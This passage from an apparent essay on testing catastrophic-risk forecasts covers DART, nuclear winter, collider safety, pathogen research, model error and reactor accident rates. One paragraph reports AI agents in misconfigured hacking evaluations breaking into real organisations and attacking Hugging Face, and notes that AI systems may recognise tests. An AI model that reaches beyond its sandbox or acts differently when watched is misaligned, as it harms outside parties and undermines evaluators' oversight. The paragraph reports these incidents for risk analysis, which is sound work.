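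Telescopes could measure the asteroid's orbit but not its mass, which is needed to calculate β. In *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 simulations with different values for the unknown quantities and found that Dimorphos had slowed by 2.7 millimetres per second, with an uncertainty of 0.1. But β would be 2.2 if the asteroid's density is 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre, about 3.6 if it is 2,400, which would match Didymos, and 4.9 if it is 3,300.

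This was strong evidence that deflection works but weak evidence that the simulations were accurate. The predicted range for β, 1 to 5, was so wide that only an extraordinary push could have contradicted it. Cheng and colleagues also point out that different combinations of strength, porosity and friction give similar values of β. A correct β would therefore not show that the modellers had the asteroid's properties right, just as you can't tell from the early case counts in an epidemic how many people each patient met.

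The asteroid's shape offered a stricter test. For *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact* (2024), researchers simulated the collision with many sets of material properties and compared the results with telescope and camera observations. The best match was a very weak pile of rubble with a density below about 2,400 kg/m³. In that simulation, the impact deformed the whole asteroid and resurfaced it. The researchers wrote in the abstract that Hera, a European spacecraft then being prepared for a visit, "may find a reshaped asteroid rather than a well-defined crater". ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) went further and suggested that there would be no crater at all.

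Hera arrived in late 2026, and its team presented the first results on 25 November. One face of Dimorphos is now flattened into a stadium-sized crater that spans the asteroid's entire width, according to IT-Online. The other regions look much as they did before the impact. Dimorphos is tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders orbit the pair. In The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*, Michael Kueppers, the mission's scientist, called the combination of a huge crater and an unchanged far side surprising.

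The simulation correctly predicted that the impact would change the asteroid's shape, but was apparently wrong that the change would be global. This result is out-of-sample, because nobody had seen the new shape when the modellers chose their best match. It is also provisional. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the early images show details no smaller than about three metres, and that researchers will spend six months measuring the crater and the asteroid's overall shape.

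Hera will also measure the mass, which should narrow the range for β. According to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025), the next update is expected to come from the mission. If the density is below 2,400, β is below about 3.6, but the first images can't confirm that.

Even a precise β would describe only one asteroid. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether β exceeds 2 across a wide range of asteroid types. Stickle and colleagues consider the method useful for asteroids up to several hundred metres wide, or about a kilometre with decades of warning. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide, roughly the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, would have about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. DART also left out much of what a real emergency would require, such as finding the asteroid in time and getting governments to agree on a launch.

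### Smoke from burning cities

Nuclear winter is much harder to test, because researchers have no equivalent of DART. The theory is that nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires would send soot into the stratosphere, where no rain could wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail across the world. Carl Sagan and four colleagues made the idea famous with a set of simulations in 1983. Each step in the theory needs its own evidence, which is much better for some steps than for others.

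The first large surrogate test went badly for the theory's supporters. In early 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan and some of his colleagues had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon and damage harvests far away. The smoke darkened the Persian Gulf and cooled it by several degrees, but it did not damage Asia's harvests. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew research aircraft through the smoke, found that there was less of it than expected and that it was paler, stayed lower and disappeared sooner. Sagan later counted the forecast among his mistakes.

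Defenders of the nuclear winter hypothesis answer that oil wells are a poor substitute for cities. The wells burned separately over a wide area, whereas a burning city can produce a firestorm, in which many fires merge and drive one powerful column of hot air upwards. The oil fires also produced less soot. Hobbs and Radke estimated that they emitted about 3,400 tonnes a day, so they would have needed four years to produce the 5 million tonnes assumed in a widely used simulation of a war between India and Pakistan.

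That answer is physically sound, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because Sagan and his colleagues knew that the fires would be at oil wells and still expected distant effects. What happened in Kuwait is therefore evidence that they were bad at estimating how much smoke a fire makes and how high it rises. It provides almost no evidence about how the climate would respond if the smoke did reach the stratosphere.

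Wildfires have since tested that later part of the chain. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia sent about 300,000 tonnes of smoke into the lower stratosphere. Nuclear-winter models predict that dark smoke will absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise further. Pengfei Yu and colleagues found that this smoke rose this way, from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and remained detectable for about eight months. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose even higher.

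The test is encouraging for the models, but the war simulations extrapolate far beyond it. Yu and colleagues estimated that only 2 percent of the Canadian smoke, about 6,000 tonnes, was black carbon, the dark soot that does most of the heating. The India and Pakistan simulation uses some 800 times as much, and simulations of a war between the United States and Russia use 150 million tonnes, or 25,000 times as much. Sunlight and ozone also destroyed some of the smoke's organic material, so the smoke thinned differently than a model without chemical reactions would predict.

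We also can't determine how cities burn by studying forest fires. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires after a nuclear explosion and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had chosen a thinly built area with too little fuel for a firestorm. The historical evidence is mixed, since Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not. The disagreement is mostly about how much fuel a modern city contains and how much of that fuel would burn. Both are easier to investigate than the climate after a nuclear war.

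At the request of Congress, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the whole chain in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee took the effects seriously but found large gaps in knowledge about every stage, including the fuel in cities, the behaviour of the fires and the height of the smoke. It called for coordinated comparisons in which different models simulate the same scenarios.

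Comparisons of this kind can show where models disagree, but not which model is right. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) quotes a warning by Trucano and others that "the use of code comparisons for validation is improper and dangerous". The paper takes a milder view, accepting that a comparison can help researchers choose between two codes, but it agrees that validation needs experiments. If every team starts with the same wrong amount of soot, their models could all produce the same wrong forecast of the winter. Surveys of the materials in real cities and measurements of large test fires would more directly check the soot estimate, which is the weakest part of the forecast.

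### Experiments that nature has already run

The experiments described so far could not have caused the catastrophe they were meant to help forecast, but physicists have sometimes had to check whether theirs could. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and found convincing physical reasons why it would not. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later put the acceptable risk at three in a million and reportedly said that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

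A similar worry arose around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a collider that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks. If a strangelet were long-lived and negatively charged, it might absorb one ordinary nucleus after another until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this was impossible, but they also wanted evidence that didn't rest on theory alone.

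They found it in cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some are heavy nuclei, and they have been striking the Moon and one another for billions of years. If collisions like Brookhaven's could start a runaway reaction, one should already have destroyed the Moon, and astronomers should see stars turning into strange matter. Such collisions have happened many times without disaster, which limits the risk in the same way that quiet years do. By the rule of three, about 150 million harmless repetitions would rule out a risk of more than 2 in 100 million.

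Arnon Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Wit Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon and got limits ranging from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions about how strangelets form and how fast they travel. Both teams at first presented such limits as enough to show that the collider was safe.

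Kent objected that a limit of 2 in 100 million is not reassuring when everyone on Earth could die. With the world population then at about 6 billion, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of Busza and colleagues' limits allows 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. He thought people should find a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad, since they are usually averse to risking a great loss.

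Kent said that the figure of 120 is the most the evidence allows, not an estimate of what would happen. The true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the limit. Otherwise they are relying on something else, which in this case was the theoretical argument.

Some of the original reassurances were also mistaken. Dar and colleagues claimed that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each. At a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

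Kent then asked what limit would be acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of events that might kill a few people below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations could make it stricter by another factor of ten million. These figures are less convincing than his criticism of the original limit, because they apply a rule for waste disposal far outside its intended use and leave out the benefits of the research. Kent concedes that the objection about benefits is partly fair. Multiplying the limit by the world's population is ordinary risk analysis, although the leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, called even that "absurd". Kent's result of 120 comes from that multiplication and doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

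Busza and colleagues withdrew the claim that their limits were enough, and said they found the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Kent warns that the limits and the theoretical arguments aren't independent, because the calculation from cosmic rays also depends on theory, for example about what happens to a strangelet after it forms. A particle created by a cosmic ray usually travels at great speed and might break up or pass through the Moon, while one created in a collider could be moving slowly. Physicists who later reviewed the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider addressed a similar gap for microscopic black holes by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop much faster particles. Their argument was stronger because this natural experiment matched the feared accident more closely.

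### When the test could cause the harm

Biologists can't always find a natural experiment like this. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters argued that the work showed a real danger and would help health officials watch for it. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape. Beard and colleagues reported conflicting estimates of that risk, so its size remains very uncertain. The United States paused funding for some research of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and the White House ordered a new pause in May 2025.

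On one reading of the government's forecast in the running example, there is only a 1 percent chance that nature can produce such a virus at all. An enhancement experiment could perhaps settle whether such a virus is possible, but the laboratory would have to create the virus to do so. The experiment would still not show how often nature would produce one, and the forecast depends on that number. Results in ferrets are also only a rough guide to how a virus would behave in people. If the virus had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping and causing the pandemic, the experiment would add as much risk as a year of the natural hazard.

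Mirror-image bacteria are a more extreme case. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite versions might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made such a bacterium, and the scientists thought that doing so was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence shows that it would be safe. Researchers can instead study how immune systems respond to individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce. These experiments don't test how a living mirror bacterium would behave, but in this case it is better to leave the top level of the hierarchy untested.

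AI systems can reach the outside world even during tests designed to be isolated. AI companies give their systems hacking tasks to learn whether they could carry out a serious cyberattack. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents in one of its own security evaluations. The evaluations did reveal what the systems could do, but only because the isolation had failed. The companies needed to test the isolation first. A separate difficulty is that an AI system may recognise when it is being tested.

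### How to choose a test

The government in the running example can afford only a few tests, so it should begin with the assumptions that could move the forecast by a factor of four. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear reactors do this with a table. They list every process that might matter, rate its importance to the question, and then rate how good the model and the existing data are. An important process with poor data comes first. Four candidates for the pandemic model might look like this:

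| Test | Assumption it bears on | Extrapolation needed | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for signs of past infection with animal viruses in farm workers' blood | How often new viruses reach people | From single infections to a pandemic | Very small |
| Predict the course of a past pandemic that the modellers did not use for calibration | How fast a virus spreads and how many it kills | To a worse virus in a different world | None |
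| Run an exercise in which hospitals lose staff and supplies | How the death rate rises when care runs out | From a few hospitals for days to all of them for months | Small, without real patients |
| Enhance a virus in a laboratory | Whether such a virus can exist | From animals to people, and from the laboratory to nature | Possibly the pandemic itself |

Before paying for a test, the government should ask how the result would change the forecast of 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the modellers assume 1,000 infections with new animal viruses a year, and the blood samples point to 4,000. If the estimated danger of each infection stayed the same, the annual probability would rise to 1 in 2,500, where the preventive programme breaks even. But if the modellers had calculated that danger by dividing the number of past outbreaks by the number of infections, their estimate of it would fall to a quarter.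 The forecast would then not change, and the survey would not help the government decide.

The hospital exercise is more promising if the modellers disagree about what happens when care runs out. One version of the model might predict that the death rate doubles, and another that it rises tenfold. The exercise is useful if the two versions predict clearly different results for it. If both predict the same result, even a perfect match with the outcome won't help the modellers choose between them.

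The next consideration is how far the result must be extrapolated, which depends on more than size. The smoke from Canada was hundreds of times too small, but the oil fires in Kuwait were also the wrong kind of fire. A large outbreak is not necessarily a better test than a small one if it spreads by a different route or strikes a country with much better hospitals. Several tests at different sizes are more informative than one, because they can show whether the model's errors grow with the size of the outbreak. If the errors do grow, the modellers have a reason to distrust the forecast for the largest pandemics.

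A test that could cause serious harm needs a stricter rule. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable limit for the risk before anyone proposes the experiment, and having people with no stake in it debate whether the evidence shows the risk is within that limit. They should assume the risk is as high as the evidence allows. They should also look for a safer test of the same assumption, such as one on a single molecule instead of a living organism. By these standards, the government should rule out the enhancement experiment and start with the past pandemic and the hospital exercise, which are cheaper and more directly relevant to its forecast.

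## Allow for factors the model leaves out

The government in the running example can test the assumptions its modellers wrote down, but it can't test for a factor nobody has thought of. Such a factor could make the true probability much higher than 1 in 10,000. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for this without knowing what the factor is.

### The correction

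A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming that the report's own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The report estimates P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but its readers want to know P(X).

The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it unsound. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to P(X). The probability that X and A are both true is P(X|A) multiplied by P(A), and the same rule applies when A is false. Therefore

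P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so they allow only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term of the formula is just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the report had instead called the catastrophe impossible, the first term would be zero, but the second would still be one in a million.

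In the running example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the pandemic model is unsound, and that the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 if the model is unsound. The sound case contributes 0.9 × 1/10,000, or 0.9 in 10,000. The unsound case contributes 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The corrected probability is 1.9 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 5,300, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that the model is unsound.

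### Why very small estimates need it most

The correction matters little when the reported probability is moderate. Ord and colleagues point out that the same small addition might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent, which barely changes the risk, or 0.001 percent into 0.002 percent, which doubles it. Even when the risk doubles, the correction deserves attention only if the stakes are very high, because the addition is tiny in absolute terms.

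A probability of 1 in 10,000 can rise much further than it can fall, so allowing for flaws in the model tends to raise the estimate, even if the model is as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it. Suppose an unsound model's estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The true risk is then either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the average of the two is about 1 in 2,000, five times the reported figure. For an event that a report calls almost certain, the same reasoning would lower the probability.

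Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a flawed argument would not forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Tiny probabilities can also be reliable. A lottery operator can trust a one in ten million chance for each ticket, partly because a fault in the draw is as likely to hurt a given ticket as to help it. P(X|not A) is then about the same as P(X|A), so the correction makes almost no difference. It can matter for a pandemic model, which lacks this symmetry.

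The correction could itself be mistaken. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90 percent chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. The reported risk of one in a billion would still become about one in ten million, because the 10 percent chance that the risk is one in a million contributes almost all of the total.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. They ask whether the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose, since a false theory such as Newton's can be accurate enough, and whether the calculations are correct. If mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest,

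P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculations pass. If the government were 98 percent confident in its theory of how infections spread, 94 percent confident in the model built on it and 98 percent confident in the code, it would be about 90 percent confident in the whole argument. That leaves the 10 percent used above.

Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's calculation, from the flow of heat out of the Earth, that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, when the modern figure is about 4.5 billion. They attribute the error to radioactivity, a then undiscovered source of heat inside the Earth. But in 1895 John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, showed that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily through its deep interior than Kelvin assumed, and geologists now think this mattered more. If so,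 Kelvin's larger mistake was in his model, and a critic could find it without new physics. Caloric, an imaginary fluid that physicists once used to explain heat, is a clearer example of a failed theory.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, when the bomb's designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the nuclear physics but left out a reaction in lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel that they expected to contribute almost nothing. Neutrons broke the lithium-7 apart, which produced more fuel for fusion, and according to Ord and colleagues this reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew how much was at stake, yet their prediction was too low by a factor of about two to four. An error of that size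 in the pandemic forecast could change the government's decision.

Ord and colleagues cite the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 as an example of a failed calculation. Software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, produced output in imperial units, but the NASA software that received it was written for metric units.

### How often careful work is wrong

Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collected figures from other kinds of careful work:

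| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retract | About 6 in 100,000 |
| The same, if every journal received the scrutiny of the leading ones | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11 percent |
| Drug doses given in hospitals | 1 to 2 percent |
| Spreadsheets in practical use | About 88 percent |

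These figures date from 2008 or earlier, and they measure different things. Most of the faulty statistical results came from rounding or copying, and many such slips don't change a paper's conclusion. Retractions miss the errors nobody has found, so they suggest a lower limit on the error rate. Ord and colleagues conclude that one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

Small chances of error add up over a long argument. One calculation of the danger from strangelets took about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk the calculation was meant to establish. If an argument has 100 steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, there is about a 10 percent chance that it contains a mistake, though perhaps not one that matters. The government's 10 percent, although a guess,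 is therefore not unreasonably high.

Some errors also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A bug in a standard search routine in the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only in very long lists. Modellers mostly test pandemic software on outbreaks of ordinary size, so they could easily miss a similar bug.

### When the equations are slightly wrong

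Castle Bravo is an example of structural model error, a flaw in the form of the model, such as a missing process or a wrong equation. Adjusting the model's parameters cannot fix it. Thompson and Smith argue that in some systems even a slight structural error eventually ruins a forecast.

Thompson and Smith call the problem of wrong equations the hawkmoth effect. They compare it with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions of a chaotic system grows until the forecast is useless. Forecasters deal with the butterfly effect by running the model from many slightly different starting points. They treat the spread of results from this set of runs, called an ensemble, as a probability distribution, but that works only if the equations are right.

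An invented insect population shows how such an error grows. Let *x* be the population as a fraction of the most that its habitat can hold. The model says that next year's population will be 4*x*(1 − *x*). In reality a parasite, which the modellers left out, multiplies that result by (1 − *x*/100), so it never kills more than 1 percent of the insects. Both populations start at exactly 0.30:

| Year | Model | Reality |
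|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The model's forecast looks excellent for three years, but by the eighth year it is four times too high. This shows only that a single path can go wrong. Thompson and Smith make the stronger claim that the probabilities also go wrong, even if the forecasters start with a perfect ensemble. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argued earlier, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, that the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its use for decisions.

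Thompson and Smith base the general claim on work by the mathematician Stephen Smale. Two systems are topologically conjugate if a continuous, reversible change of variables turns every path of one into a path of the other. Smale showed in 1966 that some systems, and all those sufficiently close to them, lack structural stability. An arbitrarily small change in the equations of such a system can produce one that is not conjugate to the original. Thompson and Smith infer that a slightly wrong model will almost certainly not be conjugate to reality, and that its probability forecasts will eventually be wildly wrong.

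Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that nobody has proved that small changes to a model's structure generally have large effects. They accept that this seems to happen in some cases, but they want evidence for each kind of model that it does happen and that it spoils forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does.

Their demand is reasonable, because losing the exact match need not produce a large error. A population that never changes is not topologically conjugate to one that shrinks by a millionth each year, since every population size stays constant in the first case but not in the second. Yet the forecasts for next year are almost the same. Smale's theorem also doesn't show that nearly all systems are unstable, or how fast forecasts go wrong in the unstable ones.

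The dispute continues. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that the criticisms fail. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer argue that Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for handling model uncertainty, but concede that the limits are serious in climate science. *Climate modelling and structural stability* adds that writers often use the term "hawkmoth effect" loosely.

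For a pandemic forecast, the government's main worry is a large omission, which can ruin the forecast without any chaos, so the outcome of this dispute matters less. Thompson and Smith observe that models often have much cruder faults than the hawkmoth effect requires, such as simulated mountains kilometres shorter than real ones. They also point to the economic models that many central banks used before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. These had no financial sector, so a banking collapse may have been impossible in them. Adding a financial sector afterwards would not prepare the models for the next surprise.

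### Why more models may not help

Thompson and Smith explain why treating the range of results from several models as the range of possible risks works less well than running one model from many starting points. Forecasters can vary each number in a starting point within its known error, but a model's structure is a set of functions that can be changed in infinitely many ways. Nobody knows how to assign probabilities to all the possible structures, and the few existing models are not a random sample of them.

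Suppose ten teams estimate the annual probability of a catastrophic pandemic, and their results fall between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. All ten models include only viruses that pass naturally from animals to people. If laboratory accidents add 3 in 10,000, the true figure is about 4 in 10,000, more than three times the highest estimate. The teams' agreement is no evidence against this higher figure, because they all left out laboratory accidents. An eleventh model would help only if it included them.

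Comparing several models can still expose mistakes, as it could for nuclear winter. But the range of their results measures only the differences between existing models, so it is usually narrower than the full uncertainty.

In its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change allowed for factors its models leave out by giving the real temperature in 2100 about a 33 percent chance of falling outside the models' 90 percent range, instead of 10 percent. The experts who made this judgement included scientists who had worked on the models, and Thompson and Smith praise them for publishing a forecast together with its limitations.

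The correction formula shows how much doubt this implies. The chance of a result outside the range is 10 percent if the models are sound and at most 100 percent if they are not. For the overall chance to be 33 percent, the experts must have put the chance that the models are unsound at 26 percent or more. The same discount can't simply be applied to the pandemic forecast, because that event lies far beyond the edge of a 90 percent range and a hidden error could multiply its probability by much more than three. No one can check the discount yet, because the temperature in 2100 is unknown.

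### What happened with nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have used fault trees for decades to calculate how often a reactor's core will be damaged, usually by overheating until the fuel melts. They give the frequency per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. Such accidents are rare, but enough reactors have run for long enough to compare the calculations with events.

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core-melt accidents at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight in 15,247. Their results and the calculated ones compare as follows:

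| Estimate | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Calculated in an American study of 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calculated in later American and German studies | Between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 2,900 |
| Calculated by the makers of two newer designs, the EPR and the AP1000 | About 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 2 million |
| Observed, by Rose and Sweeting's count | 1 in 3,700 |
| Observed, by Raju's count | 1 in 1,900 |

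The observed rate is roughly five to ten times the 1975 figure of 1 in 20,000. If that figure applies to all reactors, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The expected number of accidents in Rose and Sweeting's data would be about 0.7, and the probability of four or more would be below 1 percent. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442.

The counts differ partly because Raju includes three smaller meltdowns in France and East Germany, and partly because he counts Fukushima differently. An earthquake and tsunami there in 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors. Rose and Sweeting count one accident because the meltdowns had the same cause. Raju counts three because each reactor also adds its own years of operation to the total. This is the right way to calculate how often a reactor is damaged, but Raju's statistical test assumes that accidents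 are independent, and the Fukushima meltdowns were not. He therefore repeats the test with Fukushima as one accident, which lowers the observed rate to 1 in 2,500, and still rejects the makers' figures.

Fukushima also shows how a fault tree can go wrong. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Multiplying the individual probabilities is valid only if no single event can cause the failures together, and analysts can easily overlook such an event when it starts outside the plant.

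The comparison is less fair to the industry than it looks, though. The 1975 study examined American reactors, while the observed rates cover every country. Three Mile Island is the only accident on either list from the United States, where Rose and Sweeting count 3,731 reactor-years. Even if the study was right, there was about a 17 percent chance of an accident in that time. Some of the later calculations also gave rates at least as high as the observed one.

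Newer reactors may also be much safer. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page published by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, cites a calculation that the frequency of large radioactive releases has fallen by a factor of 1,600 from the earliest designs to those now under construction. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) also uses calculated frequencies to show how designs have improved. Such comparisons can be useful even if every calculated frequency is too low, provided the errors are similar for old and new designs. But they rely on the same method that the record gives reason to doubt.

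Raju answers that even rapid improvement over time can't reconcile the record with the makers' figures. Rose and Sweeting found that reported incidents and accidents of all sizes fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. That is a 2.5-fold drop, but reaching the makers' figures from the observed rate would take a drop of several hundredfold. Better designs might achieve more than operators' experience has, but no one will know for a long time. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that core damage happens at most once in a million reactor-years would take 3 million reactor-years without any core damage. The 443 reactors in Rose and Sweeting's calculations would need almost 7,000 years to accumulate that many.

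The past record is more useful as a value for P(X|not A). If the safety analysis for the AP1000 has a 1 percent chance of being unsound, and an unsound design is only as safe as past reactors, the unsound case contributes 1 percent of 1 in 3,700, or 1 in 370,000. The corrected rate is then about 1 in 310,000, which is six times what the maker claims but still much lower than the historical average.

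### Estimating the risk if the model is wrong

The main objection to the correction is that P(X|not A) is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is usually the hardest term to estimate. Using the reported figure unchanged also involves a guess, because it assumes either that the model can't be wrong or that the risk would be the same if it were. There are several ways to make the guess less arbitrary.

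For a pandemic worse than any on record, the historical record provides a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases whose frequency can serve as a starting point. If the record covers *n* years and the risk has stayed the same, next year is as likely as any other to have the worst pandemic of the *n* + 1 years, so the chance of a new worst pandemic next year is 1/(*n* + 1). A thousand years of records would give about 1 in 1,000, the figure used in the running example. This estimate is rough, because the world has changed a great deal in that time and early records are poor, but it doesn't depend on the model.

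The government can also work backwards and ask how large the unknown numbers would have to be to matter. This table gives the corrected annual probability, in chances per 10,000, for a range of guesses:

| Chance that the model is unsound | Risk of 1 in 1,000 if it is | Risk of 1 in 300 if it is | Risk of 1 in 100 if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 percent | 1.9 | 4.2 | 10.9 |
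| 30 percent | 3.7 | 10.7 | 30.7 |

The preventive programme breaks even at a risk of 4 in 10,000, so people who disagree about the exact inputs may still agree on whether the risk is above or below that level. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is unsound, they only have to decide whether the risk in that case would be above or below about 1 in 320.

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that every argument is unsound. Suppose another team estimates the risk from historical death tolls, without simulating how infections spread, and also gets 1 in 10,000. If each argument has a 10 percent chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 1 percent, and the corrected probability falls from 1.9 to about 1.1 in 10,000. If one argument has a 50 percent chance of being unsound when the other is, the chance that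 both are unsound is 5 percent, and the corrected probability is about 1.45 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way.

Experts can supply the remaining judgements, and Thompson and Smith recommend structured procedures such as the one the mathematician Roger Cooke described in 1991. Each expert first answers questions whose true answers only the organisers know, giving a range as well as a best guess. The organisers check how often the truth falls inside each expert's ranges and how narrow those ranges are. When they combine the experts' answers to the real question, they give more weight to those who did well on the test. The test exposes overconfidence, which an ordinary committee might mistake for knowledge. But skill at questions about past epidemics may not carry over to an unprecedented one, and all the experts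 may overlook the same factor.

Ord and colleagues suggest appointing two teams to find such factors. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, a red team tries to show that the danger is real, and each repeatedly criticises the other's work. In the running example, a red team might notice that the model leaves out laboratory accidents. The modellers should then add them to the model and reconsider the 10 percent chance that it is unsound. If part of that 10 percent allowed for laboratory accidents, leaving it unchanged would count that risk twice.

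## Check whether the forecast will change the event

If the forecast probability of the pandemic were high enough, the government in the running example would buy the preventive programme, which would halve the probability and make the forecast wrong. A forecast is called performative if its publication or use affects the outcome it predicts. Anyone judging such a forecast has to consider how people will respond to it.

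### From forecast to outcome

A forecast can change an event only if people hear it, believe it and do something they would not have done otherwise, and if their action affects the outcome. For example, a warning that persuades a government to stockpile a drug does not change the outcome if the drug turns out not to work.

A forecast's effect also depends on the type of event. *A Critique of Pandemic Catastrophe Modeling* (2019) notes that political inaction can let a small outbreak grow into a pandemic but can't make an earthquake larger. A forecast can therefore change the size of a pandemic. It can't do that for an earthquake, but it could still save lives by persuading people to strengthen their buildings.

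A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, and a self-fulfilling one makes it more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

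The second error is much harder to notice, because the hospital's records show a correct prediction but can't show whether the patient would have survived with treatment. A good track record is therefore weak evidence for a model whose predictions may be self-fulfilling.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). He meant a belief that is false at first but comes true because people act on it. He illustrated it with an imaginary bank run, in which depositors who fear the bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail.

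### Morgenstern's objection

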